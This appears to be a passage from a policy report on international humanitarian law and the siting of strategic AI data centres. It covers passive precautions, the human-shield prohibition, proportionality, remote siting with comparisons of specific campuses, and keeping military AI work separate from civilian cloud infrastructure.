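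A data centre planner could easily make the same mistake, because hardly anyone lives inside a data centre's fence. The count has to include everyone within reach of a likely attack. The law sets no safe distance, because the distance depends on the enemy's weapons and how many people live nearby. Two kilometres might be enough against accurate missiles but too little against drones that air defences often knock off course.

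The officials who approve a data centre may never have heard of Article 58. Quéguiner says the article's duties depend on civilian authorities as much as on armed forces, and Switzerland and the ICRC suggest that ministries responsible for urban planning and infrastructure send experts to their meeting. A local planning office that approves a campus for its tax revenue may be making the most important decision about the safety of the people nearby.

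### What the human-shield rule prohibits

Armies have long used protected people to ward off attacks. Schmitt's *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law* mentions cases in the American Civil War and the Franco-Prussian War. The British military manual issued at the start of the First World War only mildly criticized placing prominent civilians on trains in occupied territory to prevent attacks, saying that this "cannot be considered a commendable practice".

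The 1949 Geneva Conventions prohibited using prisoners of war and some civilians as shields, and Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I extended the ban to all civilians. Under that article, a party to a conflict must not use civilians' presence or movements to make places immune from military operations, particularly by trying to shield military objectives. It also must not direct civilians' movements for this purpose.

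A defender can break the rule by moving a military objective in among civilians, as well as by moving civilians to the objective. Quéguiner gives the example of deliberately positioning artillery in a school yard. *Human Shields*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, calls this "passive" shielding and the moving of civilians "active" shielding. For an AI project, the charge would nearly always be passive shielding, because the residents were there before the military work.

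The ICRC's *Rule 97. Human Shields* describes the ban as customary law in every kind of armed conflict and reports no official practice to the contrary. But most of its examples involve taking people to a target. Iraq threatened in 1990 to place prisoners and civilians at strategic sites, and in Bosnia captors held UN peacekeepers at ammunition bunkers, a radar site and a communications centre. Not having moved anyone would be a weak defence for a government accused of using civilians to shield a data centre, because Article 51(7) prohibits using civilians' "presence" as well as directing their movements.

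The Statute of the International Criminal Court makes the use of human shields a war crime in international armed conflicts. A prosecutor has to show that the accused "moved or otherwise took advantage of the location" of protected people and intended to shield a military objective or to shield, favour or impede military operations. Choosing a site in peacetime can't complete this crime, because no armed conflict exists yet, but officials who kept exploiting the site after war broke out might commit it. The United States and China haven't joined the court, but the United States described Iraq's use of human shields in 1990 and 1991 as a war crime, so it could hardly deny that the practice is criminal.

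### Why intent is decisive

The ICRC concludes that shielding requires a state to bring military objectives and civilians together intentionally, with the specific intent of preventing attacks on those objectives. Knowing that civilians live nearby isn't enough. Without the intent requirement, the absolute ban on human shields would clash with Article 58, which requires only feasible precautions. A small country with nowhere to put its army headquarters away from civilians would then comply with Article 58 and still be guilty of a war crime.

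A court will often have to infer the intent from what officials did. Quéguiner considers civilians who gather on a bridge of military value. If they are protesting about the destruction of other bridges, their presence is probably not evidence of the government's intentions. If they camp there for a long time and the authorities never try to remove them, he sees a clear presumption that the authorities want them to protect the bridge. The presumption is even clearer if the army tells volunteers which sites to occupy.

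Similar reasoning could apply to a military data centre. A government that lets a developer build flats next to it may only be careless. But if its defence ministry had blocked the flats for years and then supported them a week after a rival threatened the site, the change would need an explanation.

Cases with mixed motives are harder to judge. The court's definition requires an intention to shield but doesn't specify that this must be the only motive, so a prosecutor could argue that a secondary purpose is enough. The defence would probably reply that the officials would have chosen the same site even if nobody had lived there. An early site study that ranked the location first on price would support that reply.

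### Why servers and data can't be human shields

Article 51(7), rule 97 and the war crime all concern people. A separate rule forbids using medical units to shield military objectives, but no comparable rule covers a bank's computers. A government that runs its targeting model on the same machines as the national payment system, in an unstaffed building in the desert, isn't using human shields, even if it boasts that no enemy would dare to bomb the building. It is probably failing to take passive precautions, because that duty covers civilian objects. The dispute over whether data is an object would affect how much it had to do to protect the payment records.

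Most data centres have staff, so the charge may be possible after all. It would depend on why the government expected the enemy to hold back. The government was using the technicians as shields if it expected the enemy to fear killing them, but not if it expected the enemy to fear causing a banking outage, even though the technicians were in the same danger either way.

Hospital patients who live far away but depend on the data centre are a harder case. A government could count on an enemy's reluctance to let them die, but the rules refer to the "presence", "movements" or "location" of civilians, and these patients are nowhere near the target. A critic might argue that their dependence protects the data centre just as their presence would. Judges at the International Criminal Court would probably reject this argument, because the court's Statute requires them to interpret the definitions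 of crimes strictly.

### Four cases

| Case | Failure to take passive precautions | Use of human shields |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a campus near a city for cheap power | Not through the choice of site, if no military use is planned | No |
| The state moves military work into the campus | Yes, if it had a practicable alternative or neglected other precautions | Not without evidence of intent |
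| The state does so and says that the civilians nearby will protect the work | Very probably | Yes in wartime, if the campus is a military objective |
| A military headquarters has long been in a capital | Depends on whether moving it is practicable and on what else the state does | Not without evidence of intent |

The company's campus serves ordinary customers and isn't a military objective, so nobody has located a military objective near the city. A rival might bomb it anyway, for the reasons in the MAIM argument. In a war the government would still owe the residents shelters and fire-fighting, because its duty covers the dangers of military operations in general. But if the government plans to take over the campus when war comes, that planned use could make the campus a military objective even before the takeover, and approving the site would then amount to locating a military objective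 near a city.

When the state moves military work into an existing campus, the people around it now live beside a probable target. Whether the state has broken its duty depends largely on its alternatives. If the army had a dedicated cloud region with 40% of its machines idle, it had little excuse for choosing the campus. If only the campus had enough chips to run a model that the army urgently needed, the choice may have been justified. Because the duty continues, that choice can stop being justified later, for example when a remote site that was under construction becomes ready. The human-shield charge fails without evidence that officials wanted the residents as cover, even if the choice was reckless.

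A public statement that the move is "for protection" is evidence of intent to use human shields only if it means that the presence of civilians will deter an attack. A minister who says that the city has the country's best air defences is referring to protection by missiles, while one who says that the enemy would have to kill thousands of people to reach the campus is describing human shields. A boast about the banks that share the servers doesn't prove the charge, because it concerns objects rather than people. Investigators would also have to check that the minister took part in the decision or knew why others made it.

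The human-shield charge is also harder to sustain if the "strategic" work is only a civilian frontier model with no planned military use. The ICRC's definition requires a military objective to shield, and a campus doing only this work probably isn't one. Article 51(7) is slightly wider because it also mentions making "points or areas" immune, so a critic could still argue that the state had broken the treaty. The law therefore gives residents weak protection against a government that uses them to deter a strike on a civilian AI project.

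Military headquarters in cities are common. The Pentagon is across the river from Washington, and Israel's military headquarters is in central Tel Aviv. Governments want senior officers close to ministers, and in many cities housing has grown up around a site the army already occupied. Moving such a headquarters might take a decade, so a state can probably justify leaving it there if it prepares shelters and evacuation plans. But putting a new AI cluster in the basement would need its own justification. Officers can use a distant data centre over a cable, and the headquarters' long history at the site hardly justifies adding new machines.

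### The attacker's remaining duties

Under Article 51(8), a defender's violation doesn't release the attacker from its obligations to civilians. The attacker may still lawfully strike a shielded military objective if it takes the required precautions and the expected civilian harm isn't excessive. *Caught in Cross fire* (2022), a paper by the advocacy group Law for Palestine, leaves out this option. It calls shielding a form of "lawfare" because shielding forces the enemy to choose between breaking the law and giving up a legitimate target. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American president said that Iraq's placing of civilians at strategic sites would not stop the US from attacking those sites.

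The Belgian lawyer Eric David objects to attacks on targets protected by human shields. As Quéguiner summarises his argument, any of us could be used as a shield, and no military necessity would persuade us that we had to die, so we should not support a rule that we would reject in that position. But the same argument would rule out every attack expected to kill even one civilian, and the law clearly allows some of those attacks. Quéguiner adds that giving shielded targets complete immunity would reward the unlawful use of shields and encourage others to copy it.

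An attacker that goes ahead must still take the usual precautions in choosing its target and method, and must give an effective warning unless circumstances don't permit one. David thinks the attacker must first exhaust all lawful means of persuading the enemy to release the civilians, but Quéguiner finds no basis for this in treaties, manuals or state practice and regards it as a moral duty.

The rules on warnings matter for data centres because technicians often work there day and night. Quéguiner thinks a general announcement is usually enough for people living near an obvious target, but staff running an essential public service may need a more specific one. A warning can also come too early. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities on 12 April 1999 that it would attack the Serbian state broadcaster, but did not attack until 23 April, when the threat no longer seemed real. The night shift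 at a particular data centre would have learned even less from Iran's published lists of American technology companies. People who stay after a warning remain civilians, and the attacker must still protect them as far as feasible.

### Whether shielded civilians count in full

Lawyers disagree about how an attacker should weigh civilians whom the enemy is using as shields. If these civilians count in full, a government can make its military objectives legally harder to attack by committing a war crime. Under the UK's military manual, an attacker must still protect the civilians, but "the enemy's unlawful activity may be taken into account" in judging whether their deaths were proportionate. Quéguiner accepts this approach. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein goes further, saying that the test of excessive harm "must be relaxed" because shielding makes higher casualties inevitable.

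In the earlier three-site example, the attacker expected 24 casualties at the AI facility beside housing, including 15 residents. Suppose a commander judges that anything above 20 would be excessive. If everyone counts in full, the commander can't lawfully strike. If the residents count half because their government put the facility there to exploit them, the total falls to 4 + 7.5 + 5 = 16.5, and the strike becomes lawful. The residents are in the same danger in both calculations, and they count for less in the second only because of what their government intended.

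The case for counting residents used as shields in full is stronger. They have done nothing wrong and may not know what is in the building. Article 51(8) preserves the attacker's obligations to civilians after the enemy's violation, and a lower weight removes part of those obligations. The British approach also sets no figure for the discount, so a commander could discount the residents by a tenth or by nine-tenths. Full weight gives a shielding government some benefit, but the attacker can still strike if the military advantage is large enough, and prosecutors can pursue the officials responsible for the shielding.

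A planner can't rely on the rival taking this view, however, so advertising the shield could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. In the earlier model, an attacker with a weight of 2 on civilian harm refrained because its total cost of 70 exceeded the expected gain of 60. If boasting publicly about the shield led it to lower that weight to 1.4, the cost would fall to 58 and the attacker would strike.

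Some people choose to act as shields, as Yugoslav citizens did when they occupied bridges in Belgrade in 1999 and foreign activists did when they went to Iraqi military sites in 2003. Dinstein and some other lawyers treat voluntary shields as taking a direct part in hostilities, which would exclude them from the proportionality assessment and make them lawful targets. Taken literally, this view could let an army shoot protesters on their way to a bridge. Quéguiner thinks passive protesters pose too little direct threat to lose their protection, although a commander may consider that they chose to take the risk. Technicians working at a data centre aren't voluntary shields on either view, because they are there to do their jobs. If an attacker can't tell whether people are voluntary shields, it should assume that they aren't.

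### When attackers use the charge as an excuse

Neve Gordon and Nicola Perugini, who have written a history of human shielding, object that attackers use the charge to excuse civilian deaths. They are particularly concerned about people whom an army calls shields merely because they live near the fighting, which in a crowded city could be almost everyone. The army can then blame the enemy for deaths that its own bombs caused, without showing that the enemy moved civilians or chose a position because civilians were there.

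Defenders of the rule can reply that this misuses it. The rule requires specific intent, so living near a target doesn't make someone a human shield, and even a true accusation leaves the attacker's duties in place. Abandoning the ban would also remove a protection for people like the peacekeepers held at Bosnian ammunition bunkers. This is a good defence of the prohibition itself, but it works less well for the British and Dinstein's approaches to proportionality, because an attacker that may discount shielded civilians gains a legal advantage from making the accusation. Counting everyone in full would remove that advantage.

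An attacker that levels a data centre and its neighbourhood should therefore have to produce evidence about that site. A map showing homes nearby would at most support a complaint about passive precautions. Armies with headquarters in the middle of cities have an additional reason to accept this standard, since a charge based on proximity alone would apply to them too.

The charge also matters politically because it can affect whom the public blames. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Addressing the use of human shield* argues that an attacker that kills civilians can lose support among local people, its own citizens and other countries, even if the attack was lawful. This is plausible, but the argument isn't backed by measurements, so a planner can't use it to estimate how strongly the prospect of blame would deter a rival.

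A survey experiment could estimate how the defender's motive affects blame by describing the same strike and death toll to randomly assigned groups. One group would read that the defender built there for cheap power, and another that it wanted the residents as protection. The researchers would have to ask about each government separately, because people who learn of a deliberate shield may blame the defender more without blaming the attacker any less. They would also need respondents in the attacker's country, whose opinion probably matters more to its leaders than sympathy abroad.

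## Choosing a site far from populations

A state that builds its strategic AI project far from any town gives critics no grounds to accuse it of using civilians as human shields, and it puts fewer people in danger if a rival attacks. The main dispute about remote siting is whether it also makes an attack more likely.

### The proposal and its purpose

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that large AI data centres should be in remote areas, so that an attack on one wouldn't endanger a city. They draw an analogy with city avoidance, the principle by which the nuclear superpowers put missile silos and command facilities far from major cities. They don't specify a minimum distance or population limit.

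The Center for AI Safety says the purpose of building far from populations is to keep attacks from escalating into broader conflicts. A government has a strong reason to retaliate against targets other than AI projects if a strike kills two thousand of its city residents. It has less reason to do so if the strike destroys machines in an empty valley, so the two states have a better chance of confining the fight to their AI projects.

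Other parts of the MAIM proposal have the same aim. Rivals would make clear in advance how they might escalate, and would allow inspections so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs consumer services. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, so that remote ones stay easy to attack. This is modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, because a state that felt safe from retaliation might have struck first.

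Hendrycks and colleagues object to an American superintelligence programme in a desert compound partly because satellites would easily spot it and a rival could attack it pre-emptively. They don't claim that distance protects the project itself.

### City avoidance in nuclear planning

The US Air Force chose Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana for its first Minuteman missiles in 1960. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Deployment and Site Selection*, the sparse population would limit civilian casualties from an accident or attack, and the area had good roads and plenty of public land. The Air Force had earlier considered Georgia, Texas and Oklahoma, but it chose a site farther north because early Minuteman missiles fell short of their intended range of 5,500 miles and had to be launched from closer to the Soviet Union. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missiles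 on the Great Plains* adds that inland sites gave more warning of missiles launched from submarines. Avoiding populated areas was therefore a real consideration, but perhaps not the decisive one.

The same idea appeared in targeting policy. In June 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the main objective in a nuclear war should be the destruction of the enemy's forces, "not of his civilian population". The United States would hold back enough weapons to destroy Soviet society, giving Moscow a powerful incentive to spare American cities. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *McNamara’s “No Cities” Speech* (2011) recounts that the speech caused a furor because the public feared that a limited war would make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. McNamara soon played the idea down and embraced "assured destruction", though the Pentagon kept planning for smaller nuclear wars.

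A promise to spare cities means little if military targets are inside them. In 1968 the United States was planning to put anti-missile radars and interceptors in major cities as part of the Sentinel system. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, critics thought this looked like a return to an older plan to defend the whole population against a Soviet attack, and they expected Moscow to build more weapons in response. Residents also protested. In March 1969 President Nixon redirected the system to protect missile fields and moved the sites away from cities, explaining that it would no longer defend the cities. The system's location and purpose changed together, and its original location had influenced what observers thought its purpose was.

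### Where the analogy breaks down

Distance protects people much better from a conventional strike than from a nuclear one. Drell and von Hippel (1976), in *Limited Nuclear War*, considered a Soviet attack on the 150 silos around Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, with two one-megaton warheads exploding at ground level on each silo. In a 20-mile-an-hour wind, the fallout could kill people indoors as far away as the Illinois-Indiana border. A conventional missile that hits a data centre produces no fallout. The main exception would be a campus next to a nuclear power station.

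The analogy works less well for the project's owner. The Air Force spread 1,000 underground Minuteman silos across several states, miles apart. An attacker would have had to destroy hundreds of them at once, and any surviving missile could be fired back. An AI campus is a few large buildings in one place, and it can't retaliate. The United States could leave its silos in open country because they helped deter an attack, but the owner of a remote AI campus has to rely on other forces for deterrence.

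### Why training can be far from its users

While a model is being trained, the chips communicate a great deal with each other but very little with anyone outside. Engineers send in the training data, the chips work for weeks or months, and a file of weights comes out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A 100-gigabit line could send that file across a continent in under three minutes.

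A model that serves users has to answer each request as it arrives. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds to each request. Users wouldn't notice this delay in a chatbot that takes five seconds to reply. But a system that makes 200 requests in a row, each depending on the last answer, would take at least 2 seconds longer, which might matter for air defence. Civilian services can therefore often tolerate distance too, though less reliably than training can.

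The chips in a training run can't easily be far apart, because they combine their results after every step, and a step may take only seconds. If two halves of the run had to exchange 2 terabytes over that 100-gigabit line each time, the chips would be idle most of the time. Engineers can add lines or exchange results less often, but using one large site is simpler. A remote training site therefore needs an enormous power supply, which probably limits the choice of sites more than distance from users does.

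### A siting procedure

A planner comparing possible sites could work through six steps.

1. Establish how fast the system must respond. If the project only trains models, the planner can consider the whole country. If it also has to serve users within a few milliseconds, the planner should ask whether a smaller data centre could do that part elsewhere.
2. Count the people within 2, 10 and 30 kilometres, adjusting these rough distances to the rival's weapons. The inner circle is for accurate missiles, the middle one is for weapons that go astray, and the outer one takes in towns that will share the site's roads, water and emergency services. The count should include schools and workplaces, since census figures record where people sleep.
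3. Find out what else the grid connection serves. The planner should list the hospitals, water plants and homes that would lose power if an attacker destroyed the substation, the power station or the line between them.
4. Decide where the staff will live. Construction can bring in thousands of workers, and if a town grows up at the gate, the site will no longer be remote in ten years. Housing beyond the middle circle, with buses to the site, avoids this. Most researchers can work from another city.
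5. Check the available power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large AI data centres, estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to the power the computers need. A site with 1,000 megawatts (MW) of computing therefore needs 1,200 to 1,500 MW.
6. Assess how well the armed forces could defend the site. Open country makes it easier to position air defences and safer to shoot drones down, and distance from the border or coast gives more warning. But fire crews and spare parts may take longer to arrive. The site should also be far from other likely targets.

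Projects often move back towards towns because they need power. Georgetown's Steers Center points out that a "rural" data centre site is usually beside power lines and water, with willing local officials, rather than truly remote. *Are We Building AI Data Centers in the Wrong Places?* (Becher, 2025) summarises a Cornell study that recommends Nebraska, South Dakota, Montana and parts of Texas because data centres there would put less strain on water and power supplies. These places also look suitable because few people live there, but Montana still has nuclear missile fields, and a campus downwind of one could be in the path of the fallout that Drell and von Hippel described.

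A dedicated power station can remove the need for a shared grid. Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, reports that mobile gas generators helped Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, build its first Memphis data centre in four months. In Virginia and other congested markets, developers wait more than five years for power.

### Memphis and New Carlisle

Two of the largest AI campuses in the United States show how the steps can lead to different conclusions. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is in the Whitehaven area of Memphis, Tennessee, and the Amazon campus that Anthropic uses is at New Carlisle, Indiana. The comparison concerns only their locations and is useful even if neither campus is a military objective.

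Epoch AI's database puts Colossus 2's power at 1,246 MW, but Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, still lists it at 946 MW. Both figures exclude cooling. They are compatible, since Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power now | 946 or 1,246 MW | 1,037 MW |
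| Planned computing power | 1,531 MW in 2027 | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| People nearby (2020 census) | 633,000 in Memphis and 55,000 in Southaven, Mississippi | 1,900 in the town and 103,000 in South Bend, about 20 km away |
| Electricity | Company gas turbines in Mississippi | The regional utility, which also supplies homes |

Memphis does badly on the second step. At the city's average density, about 10,000 people live within 2 kilometres of the site and well over 100,000 within 10 kilometres. A proper study would count residents block by block, but this estimate is good enough to compare the two sites. Even if everyone in the town of New Carlisle lived within 2 kilometres of the Amazon buildings, they would number about a fifth of the Memphis figure. South Bend is between 10 and 30 kilometres from the buildings.

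The Memphis campus's power may be more separate from the civilian supply than New Carlisle's, which is shared. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* says the company put gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, possibly to get approval faster. If those turbines supply most of the campus, an attacker could cut its power without blacking out Memphis, although the people of Southaven would be living near the target.

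New Carlisle, Indiana, is the better of the two sites for a strategic training run, because blast and stray weapons would endanger far fewer people there. Its main weakness is also easier to fix than Colossus 2's proximity to Memphis, because the owner could build separate generators. New Carlisle is still less remote than a Montana missile field, and its planned growth could bring more housing. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of programming tools. If it also wanted to do strategic work, it could keep the existing commercial work in Memphis and train the strategic model elsewhere.

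### China's western data centres

China has encouraged remote siting for economic reasons. Its East Data West Computing programme, launched in 2022, sends computing work from crowded eastern cities to western regions with more land and cheaper power. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports a goal of 300 exaflops of national computing capacity in 2025, where one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* says that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly offer electricity subsidies of up to 50% for large facilities that use Chinese chips.

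But the most strategic work has mostly stayed in the east. According to Sinolytics, a consultancy, China's most advanced AI data centres are concentrated in its largest and richest cities, while many of the western sites do general computing and storage. A country trying to keep strategic projects away from cities would do the opposite. The pattern also suggests that cheap power and the technical ability to run AI work at a distance aren't enough to move a country's best AI computing, perhaps because the engineers, the companies and their customers are all in the east.

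Huawei's AI campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the western exceptions. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its computing power at 170 MW, rising to 351 MW in early 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Epoch lists the campus under Hohhot, a municipality of about 3.4 million people, but much of Hohhot's roughly 17,000 square kilometres is thinly populated. The official population of the nearest city can therefore overstate or understate how many people live near a site, so a planner needs to count the people around the actual buildings.

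Cheap power is enough to explain the programme, so it doesn't show that China wants to protect its civilians from a strike. But because of the programme, China already has power lines, data links and large buildings in the west, and could move strategic training there faster than a country starting from nothing.

### Whether lower civilian harm invites a strike

If a rival hesitates to kill civilians, moving them away from a site makes a strike on it easier to order. Nuclear planners have used the same reasoning. In 1974 James Schlesinger, then US defence secretary, wanted the US to be better able to hit selected Soviet military targets, arguing that this would make its threat of nuclear attack more credible. To show that a nuclear war could stay limited, he told senators that a Soviet strike on American missile silos might cause "hundreds of thousands" of casualties rather than tens of millions.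 The Pentagon later estimated 800,000 deaths, assuming extensive civil defence.

A panel of experts that included Drell found the estimate much too low, because it neglected the longer-term effects of the explosions. Drell and von Hippel concluded that any strike that did appreciable damage to American nuclear forces would cause very large civilian casualties. The episode partly supports the objection, since a low casualty estimate did help make limited nuclear war sound acceptable. It can't show that low casualties cause attacks, because no attack took place. It is also a warning to planners that officials who favour an option may underestimate the harm it would do.

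Hendrycks and colleagues have reason to welcome some of this effect, because they want governments to believe that rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance, and a threat to strike is easier to believe when the strike would kill few people. The project's owner wants the threat to be less believable. Suppose a rival would strike a city site with a probability of 10% and a remote site with a probability of 40%, and that each strike has a 60% chance of stopping the project. Choosing the remote site raises the owner's chance of losing the project to a strike from 6% to 24%. But if a strike would kill 2,000 people in the city and 50 at the remote site, the expected number of deaths falls from 200 to 20. The owner may therefore be right that the remote site is too dangerous for the project, even though it is safer for the public.

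The calculation changes if a strike could start a larger war. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks that missile strikes on many data centres would probably lead to full-scale war, possibly nuclear. Suppose that each strike, wherever it lands, has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 10 million people. The rival is four times as likely to strike the remote site, so the expected deaths are about 40,000 for that site and 10,000 for the city site. But if killing 2,000 city residents raised the chance of war to 5%, the city site would be worse again, at about 50,000.

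The argument therefore depends on whether moving civilians away reduces the chance that a strike escalates by more than it increases the chance of a strike. There is little evidence on the size of either effect. Iran's angry reaction to the strike on Bank Sepah is some evidence that civilian deaths make escalation more likely. The fourfold increase in strikes is probably too pessimistic for a truly strategic project, because under the attacker's decision rule, neighbours would hardly deter a strike on it. A remote site may then save many lives with very little loss of protection for the owner. The objection is stronger for less important projects.

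### Whether a remote site looks military

A rival may suspect that a company chose an isolated valley to hide military work. This worry is reasonable if a single site is much more isolated than the rest, but it is weaker if the developer can point to cheap land and a new power station, which an ordinary company would also want. Isolation alone wouldn't make the building a lawful target.

Putting the campus in a city wouldn't hide it. Epoch AI finds large AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and estimates their power partly from the cooling equipment visible outside. A rival's intelligence service can presumably do at least as well. The owner might still be able to hide the purpose of the work, and a government could help by requiring every new campus above a certain size to be away from towns, so that a remote location wouldn't suggest military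 use.

Some marking may even help protect other data centres. A rival that knows which site holds the strategic project has less reason to bomb a bank's data centre on suspicion, as Iran may have done in the Gulf. The disadvantage of being identified falls on the project's owner, who doesn't get this protection.

### Whether a state gains by moving alone

A government may object that it would only expose its own project while its rivals kept theirs in cities. Suppose it values the extra safety of its own civilians at 3, greater exposure of its own project at −5, and greater exposure of the rival's project at 5. Its payoffs would be as follows.

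| | Rival stays near cities | Rival builds remotely |
|---|---|---|
| State stays near cities | 0 | 5 |
| State builds remotely | −2 | 3 |

Whatever the rival does, this government gets 2 more by staying near cities than by moving. If the rival reasons the same way, both stay and get 0, although each would get 3 if both moved. They are in a prisoner's dilemma and need an agreement to escape it. thezvi gives a reason to doubt that rivals would follow a good example, since some states and groups have hidden or hardened their military targets, or deliberately placed them inside civilian infrastructure.

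The dilemma depends on the values assigned, though. If the government valued its civilians' safety at 6, it would gain by moving even if the rival never did. It would also gain if a remote site left the project only slightly more exposed, as when the rival is determined to strike anyway. Among the nuclear precedents, McNamara's plan to spare cities needed Soviet cooperation to save American lives, but the Air Force could put silos in Montana without it. The legal duty to keep military objectives away from populated areas also applies regardless of what a rival does.

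An agreement to build AI campuses far from towns would be easier to check than most rules about AI. Anyone with satellite images can measure the distance from a campus to the nearest town, whereas inspectors would need access to the computers to learn what a model is for. The two sides could begin with only new campuses above, say, 1,000 MW.

### Campuses that already exist

Most data centres are already near people. A study of 4,283 American data centres, described in NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine*, found that 97.5% are in metropolitan or micropolitan areas, meaning cities and large towns with their surroundings. The others are on average 8.5 miles from the nearest urban edge. Local generating capacity was the best predictor of their location. Developers also like the sites of closed coal plants near cities because the power lines are still in place.

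The 97.5% figure overstates how many data centres are in built-up areas, because official metropolitan areas consist of whole counties and include farmland. The New Carlisle campus, for example, is in the South Bend metropolitan area. Most of the data centres in the study have nothing to do with frontier AI, so nobody needs to move thousands of them. Epoch AI's database covers 99 large AI sites, and only some of these could train a model that a rival would consider attacking.

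For those few, a government can have the next strategic training run done at a new site while the city campus continues to serve civilian customers. Companies already build new sites as they need more power, and four of the five largest campuses that Epoch expects by 2028 are outside Memphis, including one in New Mexico with 1,750 MW. Changing the location costs least before construction starts, so a government that wants strategic training away from cities should set the conditions when it approves the site and its power supply. People near the old site remain exposed until the new one is ready.

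## Separating military AI work from civilian clouds and grids

Some military AI work is needed before a remote campus could be built, and some has to run close to the forces that use it. A state can still protect civilians by keeping this work on machines, in buildings and on power lines that civilians don't use. These steps are among the passive precautions that a state must take where feasible, although UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty requires strict physical separation.

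Cloud companies often use "separation" to mean logical separation, in which encryption and access controls can stop two customers on the same computer from reading each other's data. This does not protect against a missile. Physical separation can mean a different server, a locked room or a different building, and only a different building does much against blast and fire. Hickey and colleagues warn that if military and civilian data share hardware, an attacker may argue that the hardware contributes to military action, even if software keeps the data apart.

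### A state-owned data centre

The strongest option is a data centre that the state owns and uses only for military work. South Korea's Defense Integrated Data Center holds sensitive military documents and operational plans. According to Just Security, North Korean cyberattacks on it in 2017 didn't affect civilian data and services because the centre was separate. This is only indirect evidence about missile strikes. Storing documents also takes far less computing than training a large model, so the example doesn't show that a state could run a frontier AI project this way.

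The main cost of separation is buying spare computing capacity. Suppose an army needs 2,000 AI chips on an ordinary day and 10,000 in a crisis. In a commercial cloud, it can rent the other 8,000 only when needed, if the provider has them available. In its own data centre, it has to buy all 10,000 and leave 80% of them idle most of the time. It could lend the idle chips to climate researchers, who can stop at an hour's notice, but lending them to a payment system would undo the separation.

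A state-owned centre is also slower to set up. ICT4Peace explains that militaries increasingly buy computing because companies can often supply more advanced systems than governments can build, and supply them sooner. Israel gives a similar reason for relying on commercial clouds. UNIDIR goes further, describing commercial providers as the only ones currently able to manage computing on the scale modern militaries want. South Korea's choice is therefore easiest to copy for stored intelligence and modest AI systems.

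### A dedicated commercial region or building

A state can instead pay a cloud company to run data centres that only the armed forces use. The Pentagon does some of this under its main cloud contract, the $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Copp and O'Brien (2022) report that it covers unclassified, secret and top-secret data. Parts of the armed forces place their own orders under it, and the Navy announced orders to all four companies on the contract through DVIDS, the US military's media service. OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) describes a two-and-a-half-year order for Amazon computing outside the Pentagon's own property.

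Whether civilians share the buildings depends partly on rules from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), so it can't be determined from the contract alone. DISA sorts information into four "impact levels". The table follows its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025).

| Level | Typical information | Who may share the hardware | Does the separation rule cover the building? |
|---|---|---|---|
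| 2 | Public | Any customer | No |
| 4 | Sensitive but unclassified | Any customer, with strong logical separation | No |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified, and some national security systems | Federal agencies only | No |
| 6 | Classified up to Secret | Federal agencies only | Yes, it must have approval for classified work |

One passage of the rules seems to allow logical separation at Level 5 also, but the specific requirement for that level is physical separation from non-federal customers. Microsoft's *DoD IL5 overview* repeats this requirement.

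A company can follow these rules and still leave civilians exposed. Below Level 6, a military server may be in the same hall as a bank's. The rules let the Pentagon treat equipment in a commercial data centre as "virtually on-premises" if it is in a cage, a separate room or at least locked cabinets, and meets other security conditions. A locked cabinet won't stop a fire from reaching the bank's machines. At Levels 5 and 6, civilian federal agencies may share the hardware itself, so an office that pays pensions could be running on the same computers as a military command.

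The rules have this gap because they are meant to protect data. DISA requires facilities under exclusive American legal jurisdiction so that foreigners can't seize or misuse the information. The contracting rule, *Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas*, keeps most of this data in the United States, which shifts much of the risk from people in cities such as Dubai or Amsterdam to people there. As an exception, DISA lets content delivery networks hold copies of nonsensitive data anywhere in the world to speed up access.

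Microsoft's Pentagon-only regions go further than the Level 5 minimum by also excluding civilian agencies. Amazon offers similar regions at secret locations, according to The Intercept. A planner should still ask whether a region occupies whole buildings or only part of a larger site.

A dedicated region slows work less than a state-owned centre does because the provider already has the designs and the engineers, but approvals still take time. Under DISA's rules, when a company builds a private copy of an approved commercial service for the Pentagon, officials have to reassess parts of it because the equipment and location are new. The newest chips and models may therefore reach military users late. The armed forces also lose the ability to borrow ordinary commercial machines in a crisis, which is one of the main attractions of the cloud.

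### Isolated modules

A module is a small data centre, often in a container, that the armed forces can put on a base. Amazon makes the Pentagon self-contained modules that can operate in places with little infrastructure. Google sells an appliance that is air-gapped, meaning it doesn't connect to the public internet, and Google Cloud says military customers have sole custody of it.

Modules are much too small for frontier training. If a module holds 500 chips, matching the 500,000 chips Anthropic used in Indiana would take 1,000 modules. Running a finished model is more practical. Ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each could barely hold a model with a trillion weights, so one module could run dozens of copies. Nearby users would also get faster answers than they would from a distant data centre.

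How well a module protects civilians depends on where it stands. A module on a military base may protect them better than a dedicated building in a suburb would. A module in the car park of a commercial data centre gives them little protection, even if it has its own locks and network.

### Keeping essential services elsewhere

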